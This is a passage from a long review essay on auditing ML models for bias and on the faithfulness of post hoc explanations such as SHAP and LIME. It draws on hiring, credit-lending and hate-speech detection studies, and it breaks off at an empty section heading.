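They also found a problem that no employer could have found by testing only its own results. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. It was higher probably because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same results. In the data from the 83,000 invented applications, by contrast, applicants failed everywhere about as often as they would have if the decisions were independent. Each employer might have recommended applicants from every group at the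 same rate while the same individuals were rejected repeatedly.

The study has the usual limits of an outcome test. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not compare error rates or say whether a fairer model would have worked as well. They found the gaps without an explanation of the models, but they need one to learn the cause. According to Stanford University (2026), they do not yet know why the tools are biased, and they argue that the findings show a need for more transparency. One possible cause is the choice of employees for the models to imitate, but the researchers could not see how pymetrics had developed its models.

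### What an audit establishes

The earlier pymetrics result was accurate, but the question was too broad. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use AI in hiring to publish audits, may lead to the same mistake. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to combine data from different positions and employers. They want auditors to report each position separately.

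No agreed procedure prevents such choices from deciding the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that an audit produces information, which regulators, courts or the public must then use to hold anyone accountable. The audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. A strong audit states the auditor's questions and thresholds, and where the data were incomplete. Diakopoulos also accepts that some effects on society appear too slowly for an audit to catch.

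An audit also describes a model only as it was at the time, so the result may be out of date once the provider changes the model. Burt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no one can ever certify a model as free from risk, so their guide calls for repeated reviews. Metaxa hopes organisations will ask for an audit before they sign a contract for an AI tool. An employer that did so with pymetrics would have needed to ask for the figures on its own positions, because the combined figures looked fine.

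## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

Bommasani and colleagues could show that pymetrics's models disadvantaged black applicants for some positions, but not why. An explanation might have revealed the cause if it described the models correctly. Rudin thinks post hoc explanations are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, while Ribeiro and colleagues think they are faithful enough to expose a bad model. People who test outcomes first can postpone deciding whether explanations are correct, because their measurements do not depend on them.

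### Testing an explanation without the right answer

A lender can check a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but it cannot check an explanation this way. If the explanation attributes 12 points of an applicant's risk to late payments, the lender has no true number to compare that with, and no later event will reveal one. There may not even be a single true number, since SHAP divides the same prediction differently when the baseline changes. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by checking for results that should follow if an explanation is faithful.

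One common test of an explanation is to change the inputs it marks as important. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, describe two versions for text models. A researcher can delete the words with the highest importance scores and measure how far the model's confidence falls, or keep only those words and check whether the confidence stays high. Suppose a model classifies a message as a complaint with 90% confidence. If deleting the three top-scoring words lowers this to 30%, and deleting three random words lowers it only to 85%, the explanation has probably found words that affect the model's prediction.

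But a sentence with words missing looks unlike the training data, and that alone may lower the model's confidence. Dhaini and colleagues therefore also used a gentler version, which partly masks each word according to its score. Another option is to retrain the model without the top inputs, so that its training data has the same gaps. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often need to explain models they cannot retrain. Retraining also produces a different model, a drawback that Fisher and colleagues noted.

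Researchers can also train a model to follow a known rule and check whether an explanation identifies it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they taught a model to recognise wolves by the snow. Dhaini and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and trained models to identify the gender, so a faithful explanation should point to those words. However, a method may find one obvious rule and still fail on a credit model with hundreds of overlapping inputs.

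A third kind of test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. The randomised model has learned nothing, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot have depended much on what the original model learned. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because it can change with the weights and still be wrong both times.

If the explanation is itself a small model, as with LIME, researchers can easily count how often its predictions match the original model's. Many studies call this figure fidelity. It measures only whether the predictions agree, and Rudin pointed out that the small model can reach the same predictions for different reasons.

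### Conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another. The data scientists minded if the methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if the methods merely gave different numbers, since the numbers mean different things.

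The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations, $E_a$ and $E_b$, have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Three stricter versions count an input only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both in both explanations. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs. One is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The other is the share of pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order.

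The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to measure how fast the prediction changes with each input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but any two lists of five inputs out of seven share at least three, so the score could not have fallen below 0.6.

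The conflicts were worse on credit data with 20 inputs, and worse still for a model that sorted news by topic. With photographs, agreement between methods depended on what they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven followed personal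 rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The study's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Still, choosing explanations by intuition is a bad habit. A doctor who expected asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous would have rejected the explanation that exposed the fault in the pneumonia model.

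Two explanations can conflict even when both are correct. Suppose each extra $1,000 of debt adds one point to the predicted risk, and an applicant owes $5,000 when the average is $10,000. A gradient method gives debt a score of +1, because more debt would raise her risk. SHAP gives it −5, because she owes $5,000 less than average. Agreement does not prove that explanations are right, either. LIME and SHAP gave Dana similar numbers, but neither showed how her two factors worked together. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. That might spare practitioners some confusion, but they would still have to find out whether the explanations were faithful.

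*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank correlated inputs in a way that is faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has been checked by computer. Suppose a lender has two nearly identical measures of past mortgage trouble. It trains its model twice, and the two versions are equally accurate, but the first happens to rely on one measure and the second on the other. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change between them, so it is not stable. The lender can avoid this by not ranking the two measures against each other, but then the ranking is incomplete.

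### Why SHAP can mislead about small changes

People often use an attribution to infer what would happen if an input changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024) that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

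Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, the method gives each input the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods in the disagreement study.

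Suppose a model's only input is utilisation, and it predicts a 20% risk for an applicant at 60% utilisation and 15% on average. Completeness requires her attribution to be the difference, 5 points. But if she borrowed a little more, her predicted risk might rise to 25% or fall to 15%. The average can be 15% in both cases, because it also depends on the predictions for other people, so the 5 points show only that her predicted risk is above average.

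The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's own value, that the baseline includes some cases further away, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave differently in the two regions. Moderately large neural networks meet these conditions. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, the family then contains a model that has both.

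Suppose someone adopts a rule for deciding from the attribution whether more borrowing would raise or lower the risk. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right about the least favourable model in which the risk rises, and sensitivity the same for models in which it falls. Then, whatever the rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee anything better.

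The theorem concerns worst cases, and training might produce models that are easier to interpret. To check, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at finding which direction to change an input and at finding which inputs the model was most sensitive to. LIME and two simpler gradient methods, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, which are not flexible enough to meet its assumptions. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to treat SHAP values as advice about small changes, but a much weaker reason to distrust every explanation of a simple credit model.

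### When an explanation adds information

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether an explanation reveals more than the prediction alone about how a model treats other cases.

They start from the set of models a person considers possible, given what she knows. When she learns the prediction for one applicant, she can rule out every model that would have predicted something else. The rest form the set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. When she also sees the explanation, she can rule out the models that would have produced a different one, which leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

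$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

where $S$ is a random sample of other applicants and the bar with $S$ means that only the predictions for that sample count. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out at least one combination of predictions for the sample. This is a low bar, but common methods fail to clear it when the person knows too little about the model.

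| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth models in general | The slope is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a known maximum depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same decision) | Decision trees of any depth | The rule has no exceptions, or the trees have a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth and smooth models | It is certain to be the closest one, or the trees have a known maximum depth |

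In the gradient case, a model can follow a straight line with tiny ripples, so its slope at one point depends on the ripple and could be anything. The proof for SHAP relies on a tree of unlimited depth, which can put each of the other applicants in a separate compartment too small to affect the explanation.

SHAP fails the test even for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, although its values for additive models are exact. Each value gives the height of an input's curve at the applicant's position, measured from the average. If the curve can have any number of steps, that value gives no information about the height at the next position. Someone who can read the model sees the whole curve. Collecting more SHAP explanations does not help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

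A counterfactual is more useful if the lender can guarantee that it is the closest one, because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must then get the same decision she did. But the programs used in practice to search for counterfactuals rarely guarantee this.

Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing explanations with other facts, such as a limit on the model's complexity or evidence that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. A lender knows how deep its trees are, so the negative result for unlimited trees does not strictly apply to it, but it may still learn little if the trees are deep. The proof for trees with at most $K$ levels of splits uses a sample of about $2^K$ applicants, which is eight for three levels but more than a billion for 30.

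The definition is also strict in that it counts only what an explanation rules out for certain. It would treat an explanation that made some behaviour much less likely as uninformative. The researchers accept that uninformative explanations can still give useful hints to a developer looking for errors. They are more worried about legal disputes and safety, where people need to rely on what an explanation seems to show.

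### Explanations that fit some groups less well

Explanations can also be faithful on average but much less faithful for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets and counted how often LIME's local imitations made the same yes-or-no prediction as the model. The table gives the average difference in agreement between groups, in percentage points.

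| Prediction | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For the bar exam, explanations for the racial group with the lowest faithfulness scored 21.4 points below the overall average. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest.

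SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, but only because its numbers always add up to the prediction, which is poor evidence of faithfulness. When the researchers shortened the explanations by keeping only some of the inputs, SHAP had gaps too.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that unequal errors distort the apparent fairness of the model. Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and its imitation approves 50% and 47%. Someone who studied only the imitation would see a gap of 3 points instead of 10. The missing 7 points equal the difference between the imitation's average errors in the two groups. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so an imitation can show the right gap and still be wrong about many individuals.

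One remedy they tried was to retrain LIME's imitations with extra weight on the cases those imitations got wrong, which reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. Another was to balance the groups in the data used to train a decision-tree imitation, which mostly did not help. They also simulated a law school admissions officer who relied on the explanations, and estimated that unequal faithfulness could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. That figure depends on assumptions borrowed from experiments on a different task, so it is only an illustration.

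In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used artificial data, changing one thing at a time, to study why explanations are less faithful to the model for some groups than for others. Unequal group sizes produced gaps of at most 1.6 points in LIME's faithfulness. The gap reached 27.6 points when the model was a neural network and an input was related to the outcome differently in the two groups. Including group membership as an input to the model reduced that gap, but US lenders generally cannot legally do this.

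Dhaini and colleagues extended the question to language models. They tested six explanation methods on five small models, using seven measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity, and found a statistically significant difference between male and female examples in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations. Differences remained when they trained models from scratch on sentences balanced by gender. But the figure overstates the likely problem in practice, because in half the datasets the model's task was to identify gender. On a text version of the COMPAS data, the gentler tests of faithfulness found significant differences in fewer than 40% of runs. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a similar question about the reasons chatbots write for their decisions, though with an indirect measure of faithfulness.

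### How defenders can reply

Defenders of explanation methods can accept all this and reply that a lender only needs a method that works for its own model and purpose, not for every possible model, and that it can test whether a method does. For example, it could take 500 past applicants, change one input at a time, and check whether the score moved in the direction the explanations predicted. Blattner and Spiess took a similar approach when they tested commercial tools on credit models.

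This test is a good reply to the disagreement study, because it gives practitioners a better reason than habit to choose a method. It also makes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem much less of an objection, since the theorem concerns what a method can guarantee before anyone has tested it on the model. If the lender reports results for each group separately, it will also notice whether explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others. However, the lender has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, and it can test only uses for which it can find out the right answer.

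If the lender can find the right answer by querying the model, it may not need the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues make this point and calculate how many queries direct testing would take. Suppose the model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and the lender wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. Checking ten inputs together would take about 20,000 queries. A computer can manage that, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the lender could not check hundreds of inputs together this way.

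Another reply is to group correlated inputs. A lender can combine its measures of mortgage trouble and report one number for the group, which no longer depends on which measure the model uses. This deals with the instability described in *The Attribution Impossibility*, but not with the result for SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues extend to groups of inputs. Grouping can also hide a proxy for race. If the lender puts census blocks in a group called "housing", a reader cannot tell whether the group's score comes from the applicant's rent or her neighbours' race.

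Defenders can also ask narrower questions. "Why was she refused?" has no single answer, but one query to the model can answer "Would she have been approved with 30% utilisation?" An answer checked this way is faithful even if the model is a huge neural network, so neither Rudin's objection to imitations nor the disagreement between methods applies, though the answer covers only the case that someone checked.

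In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that post hoc explanation methods cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to every group. This seems too pessimistic about direct uses of a protected characteristic such as sex, which a lender can detect by changing an applicant's recorded sex and querying the model again. The conclusion is more convincing for proxies, which this check misses.

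Narrow questions also give up the chance to find problems that nobody had thought to test for, which Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations to reveal. A lender that suspects census blocks are acting as a proxy can ask about them. But if the proxy is a combination of five harmless-looking inputs, the lender needs a faithful explanation that does not depend on knowing in advance what to check, and these replies do not provide one.

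## Whether explaining a model reveals and reduces bias

Even a completely faithful explanation can fail to show that a model is biased. Suppose a lender serves two districts, and its model approves everyone in district 1 and nobody in district 2. The model's inputs include each applicant's district but not whether she belongs to group A or group B. In group A, 80% of applicants live in district 1, and in group B only 20% do. The model therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. An explanation that reports only what the model uses will correctly attribute nothing to group membership, even though district acts as a proxy for it.

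A model can also rely on group membership and still approve both groups at the same rate. Suppose a second model takes each applicant's group as an input and approves only members of group A who live in district 1 and members of group B who live in district 2. It approves 80% of each group, so its ratio is 1, yet changing the group in any applicant's file would reverse the decision. Anyone who judged the two models only by the attribution to group membership would pass the one with a ratio of 0.25 and reject the one with equal approval rates. Members of group B in district 1 could still complain that the second model refuses them because of their group, but that is a different fault from a gap in approval rates.

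Deck and colleagues point out that, in general, a low importance score for a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to satisfy fairness measures that compare groups. Some of the articles they reviewed nevertheless treat a low score as a guarantee of equal approval rates. *Beyond XAI* cites a survey in which most studies of bias in language models used feature attribution, and likens this approach to assuming that a model is fair if it ignores group membership.

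Sometimes a model must use a protected characteristic to make fair predictions. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests that colleges use to predict success. Students who can afford training and a second attempt may score higher than equally able students who cannot, so the same score can mean different things in different groups. A model can allow for this if its inputs include the student's group.

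### Certifying, diagnosing and repairing

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims into seven kinds. One is the general claim that explanation makes AI fairer, with no detail about how or for whom. Three concern people's opinions. Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether a system is fair, make them see it as fairer, or let them apply their own ideas of fairness. The other three concern formal measures such as approval rates, and anyone with the right data can test them. In these, explanations are supposed to help certify a model as fair, find the cause of a gap, or repair the model.

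| Task | Question | Answer in the district example |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying fairness | Does the model meet a stated standard, such as a ratio of at least 0.80? | No. Counting approvals shows this, and the zero for group membership hides it |
| Finding a cause | Which inputs produce the gap? | District produces all of it |
| Repairing the model | Is there another model that does the job with a smaller gap? | That depends on what else the lender knows about its applicants |

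Explanations are least useful for certifying that a model is fair, partly because of proxies and partly because the people who produce explanations can be dishonest. Deck and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers produced innocent-looking explanations for unfair models, a practice known as fairwashing. One method is to build a simple model that makes nearly the same decisions as the original for more acceptable reasons. A company with several models that predict about equally well can also mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing the model whose explanation looks best. People outside the company usually see only the explanation it decides to publish.

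Early explanation tools also had few functions for finding bias. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) used the COMPAS data to assess LIME, an IBM toolkit, the importance scores of a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) and the weights of a logistic regression. All four could identify influential inputs, but none had a function for examining characteristics that the user had marked as sensitive, and they credited only the IBM toolkit with a fairness check. The regression's weights did show that being African American was among the strongest influences on the predicted score, because race was one of the inputs. But Alikhademi and colleagues warned that a user could easily overlook proxies for sensitive characteristics. They recorded only whether each function existed, not how well it worked, and tools may have improved since 2021.

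Explanations can reveal one kind of unfairness that approval rates don't show. Two groups may have equal approval rates, but the people refused in one group may be much further from approval than those refused in the other. Counterfactual explanations measure this distance, although Deck and colleagues note that a model's developer can manipulate these explanations too.

### Finding the inputs behind a gap

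An attribution to group membership cannot reveal a proxy, but attributions to the other inputs can if the lender compares them between groups. Shapley values add up to the difference between a prediction and the baseline. If everyone has the same baseline, the gap between two groups therefore divides among the inputs in the same way:

$$E[f(X)\mid A] - E[f(X)\mid B] \;=\; \sum_i \bigl(E[\phi_i \mid A] - E[\phi_i \mid B]\bigr)$$

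Here $f(X)$ is the model's output for an applicant, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of input $i$, and $E[\,\cdot \mid A]$ is the average over group A. In the district example, if the groups are equally large, half of all applicants live in district 1 and the baseline is 0.5. The Shapley value of district is then +0.5 for applicants in district 1 and −0.5 for those in district 2. Its average is +0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference, 0.6, is the whole gap between the groups' approval rates of 80% and 20%.

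The calculation finds the proxy even if nobody suspected it. But it requires data on each applicant's group, and a lender with that data can already compare approval rates across groups. So this kind of explanation can add to an outcome test, but the lender has no reason to wait for the explanation before running the test.

Blattner and Spiess tested how well such tools work on real credit data. One of the three national credit bureaus supplied records from 2009 to 2017, and the researchers selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Their models predicted whether a person would seriously default on any card, or go bankrupt, within two years of getting the new card. They used about half of the just over 600,000 records for training and the rest for testing. The records did not include race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.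 They compared black and Hispanic applicants, combined into one minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants.

The researchers built four models without using race: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of boosted trees and a large neural network. The last two used all 652 inputs. For each model, they set the cut-off where they expected 5% of approved applicants to default. The adverse impact ratio was 0.66 for the regression, 0.68 for the small network, 0.73 for the boosted trees and 0.81 for the large network. The two complex models were also more accurate. The logistic regression, the most familiar kind of model, had the largest gap, though they caution that lenders have refined their own simple models over decades and may get better results from them.

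Six of the seven technology companies then named the ten inputs they thought contributed most to the gap in each model. The researchers added answers from three open-source methods. Most answers combined how much each input mattered to the model's predictions with how closely it was related to race. Some did this by comparing average Shapley values between the groups, as in the formula above. Three answers did not use importance scores. Two came from changing or removing extreme values of one input at a time and checking whether the gap shrank. The third listed the inputs that best predicted race, whether or not the credit model relied on them.

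Nobody knew the true causes of the gap, so the researchers tested the tools' answers indirectly. If bankruptcies cause a gap, for example, it should shrink when both groups have had equally many. The researchers drew extra white applicants until the groups matched on the input a tool had named. Then they recalculated the adverse impact ratio and checked whether it had improved more than when they matched the groups on randomly chosen inputs.

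| Method behind the answer | Better than random choice, one input | Better than random choice, three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and relation to race (6 answers) | 98% | 83% |
| LIME or permutation importance, and relation to race (2 answers) | 88% | 94% |
| No importance scores (3 answers) | 19% | 38% |

Importance scores clearly helped, and the method used to produce them did not matter much. For the boosted trees, matching the groups on one input identified by the scores raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random input. With three inputs, the increases were 0.24 and 0.10. But the choice of tool still mattered, because the worst of the six SHAP-based answers beat random choice in only a quarter of the tests with three inputs.

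Beating a random choice is also a fairly low standard when a model has hundreds of inputs, many of which hardly matter. In their other, harder test, the researchers changed all ten named inputs in the direction that should have helped minority applicants and left the rest of each file alone. This narrowed the gap in approval rates for only 4% of the lists with the boosted trees and 14% with the large neural network. It narrowed the gap in average predicted risk more often, for 68% and 75% of the lists respectively.

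The two tests gave such different results partly because credit inputs are correlated. A sample with equal bankruptcies has more similar records of missed payments, since people who go bankrupt have usually missed payments too. Changing only the number of bankruptcies leaves the missed payments unchanged, and these can still count against the applicant. A named input is therefore better read as a sign that it and the inputs closely correlated with it contribute to the gap, and Blattner and Spiess warn against treating it as a cause on its own.

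The tools that did best in the matching test also tended to agree with one another. They shared about eight of the ten inputs for the simple models and almost six for the complex ones. Grouping inputs by the kind of information they contain raised the figure for the complex models to nearly seven. The tools that did badly shared less than one input on average.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

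A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same purpose with smaller gaps between groups. Such alternatives matter in US fair-lending law, which Blattner and Spiess described as it stood in 2023. A person who claims that a lender's practice is discriminatory in its effect must first show that it disproportionately affects a protected group. The lender can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The accuser can still win by showing that an alternative would reasonably meet that need with less effect on the group.

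The traditional repair is to drop or adjust the inputs that contribute most to the gap, which requires explaining the model first. For example, a lender might replace income with the debt-to-income ratio. The study could therefore test whether a good explanation leads to a good repair.

Companies proposed alternatives to the researchers' models in several ways. Two dropped the inputs they had linked most closely to the gap. One kept the inputs but gave some of the past cases more weight in training. Two others used automated searches, and the researchers added a search of their own, called joint optimisation. It trains the model to keep both its errors and the gap small:

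$$\min_f \;\; \text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(f), \qquad \text{gap}(f) = \frac{\lvert\, \bar r_{\text{minority}} - \bar r_{\text{other}} \,\rvert}{\sigma}$$

The gap is the difference between the two groups' average predicted risks, $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions, $\sigma$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts. A weight of zero gives an ordinary model. Raising it produces a series of models with smaller gaps and usually lower accuracy, and the lender can choose among them.

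One of the companies combined joint optimisation with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks each version of the credit model for disparities and the learning algorithm uses the result to improve the next version. The other company's search tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, and left the lender to measure the accuracy and the gap of each resulting model. None of the three searches required an explanation of why the original model had a gap.

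Dropping inputs worked badly. With the boosted trees, one attempt reduced the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without reducing the gap. Changing the weights of past cases had almost no effect, perhaps because the company used only four different weights. The automated searches did much better. The table shows the fairest model from each search when the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 20%. The ratios are calculated from the rounded approval rates.

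| Boosted trees | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Change in false approvals, minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 56% | about 78% | 0.72 | – |
| Search 1 | 66% | 80% | 0.83 | +7 points |
| Search 2 | 67% | 78% | 0.86 | +8 points |
| Search 3 | 76% | 86% | 0.88 | +16 points |

The last column covers people who were approved and later defaulted. These extra approvals harm both the lender and the borrowers who cannot repay. The study also reports fewer wrongful refusals, but those figures cannot all be right, because one shows a rate of about 20% falling by 23 percentage points.

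Search 3 also approved more white applicants, so part of its improvement may come from more lenient lending. The ratio also rose to about 0.80 with the original models when the researchers changed only the cut-off, moving it to between 30% and 40%. But leniency is unlikely to explain all the gains. For models that two of the companies had built themselves, automated searches also produced good results on the gap in average predicted risk, which does not depend on a cut-off.

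The searches remained useful on a second sample, in which 28% of applicants belonged to the minority group instead of about 20%. There they raised the ratio by roughly ten percentage points and lowered the AUC by about three. When the researchers withheld the race data for this sample, two of the methods still found fairer models, but the same improvement in fairness lowered the AUC by another one or two points. This result is encouraging for lenders, some of whom worry that using race to train a fairer model would itself count as illegal discrimination.

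An explanation can correctly identify the cause of a gap without leading to a fix. Suppose the lender in the opening example also records each applicant's nearest branch, and each district has one branch. The original model uses district, and the explanation shows this. If the lender drops district and retrains the model, the new model can use the branch to make the same decisions. Something similar probably happened with the credit data, which had 652 overlapping inputs, although the loss of accuracy shows that the remaining inputs were not perfect substitutes. FinRegLab suggests that the automated searches did better because they considered more inputs.

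### How far the lending results reach

A supporter of explanation could object that the study tested a crude use of it. The companies dropped inputs mechanically, and the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs. An analyst who knew what each input meant might have transformed it instead of dropping it, as lenders did with income. Blattner and Spiess conclude only that explanations do not lead to fairer models when people use them "mechanically", and that they complement a search for fairer models but cannot replace it.

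The models were also less refined than those that lenders use. They began with large gaps, and a lender that has already spent years reducing its gaps might gain less from an automated search. Combining black and Hispanic applicants could have hidden cases where a model helped one group more than the other. The researchers did not know whether applicants whom card companies had refused would have defaulted, so the default figures may not describe all applicants. They also examined only explanations added after training, so they did not test Rudin's argument for readable models.

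A lender that uses an automated search to find alternative models still has to choose a measure of fairness and decide how much accuracy to give up, and the researchers found that the law gives little guidance on this. No search did best on every model and every measure, and the researchers suspect that each did best on the measure it was set up to optimize. The lender may also want an explanation of the alternative it chooses, to check that the model does not rely on an obvious proxy or on something that would embarrass the company.

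### When the model can see the group

A credit model usually has no direct information about race, but a model that detects hate speech often does, because comments mention the groups they are about. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations could be used to find biased predictions, choose the fairest model and reduce bias during training. They used five language models, 16 variants of explanation methods and two collections of online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion.

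To measure the bias of one prediction, the researchers replaced the words for a group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how far the model's predicted probability moved. If there are only two groups, the formula is:

$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \lvert\, f(x) - f(x') \,\rvert$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, $x$ is the comment and $x'$ is the altered version. For each comment, they also noted the largest importance score that an explanation gave to any word for a group, ignoring whether it was positive or negative.

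With the best methods, predictions with high scores tended to be the unfair ones. In one test, the researchers used one method to score 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race, then flagged the half with the highest scores. On average, changing the group moved the flagged predictions by 5.02 percentage points and the others by 0.09. Asking a language model to judge whether the predictions relied on bias worked less well. The larger of the two models they tried flagged 399 predictions, which moved by 4.42 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

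This is good evidence that the explanations detected something real, but they agree with the unfairness measure partly because the two procedures are similar. Some of the best explanation methods delete a word and measure how the prediction changes, and the researchers measured unfairness by replacing words. Anyone who has a list of such words can also replace them directly. Both procedures miss proxies, such as a way of writing that is more common in one group.

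Explanations were less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of each language model, some of which they had trained or instructed to be less biased. They ranked the versions by average importance score on a few hundred comments, and by unfairness measured directly on the same comments. Then they checked both rankings against the versions' unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as direct measurement. They suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the importance scores, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Explanations also often took more computing power, and the researchers advise against using them to choose between models.

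But direct measurement has limits too. When the researchers tried to predict which version would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither the importance scores nor the gaps in the few hundred comments did better than chance. A lender or city that compares models on a small sample could misjudge which has the smallest gaps, even without using explanations.

Explanations did help with repair. During training, the researchers added a penalty for relying on words that name a group:

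$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{debias}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's ordinary errors, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average importance of the group words, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. Training with the penalty consistently reduced the gap between groups in how often the model missed hateful comments. It also reduced other gaps for some kinds of bias, usually with little loss of accuracy.

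The procedure resembles joint optimisation for credit models, except that the penalty applies to an explanation instead of the gap itself. It also depended on measuring fairness directly, because the researchers tried several penalties and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and measured fairness. They think this is why they had more success than an earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues, which chose the penalty by accuracy alone.

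Repairing a model this way can make the explanation a less reliable check for bias. Some of the methods tested estimate a word's importance from a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each word. After training with a penalty on attention to group words, attention-based explanations became much worse at finding the bias that remained. Explanations based on deleting words were hardly affected. A developer who uses one kind of explanation to train a model should check the result with a different kind, or preferably by changing the groups mentioned in the comments to see whether its output changes.

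### Flaws nobody thought to look for

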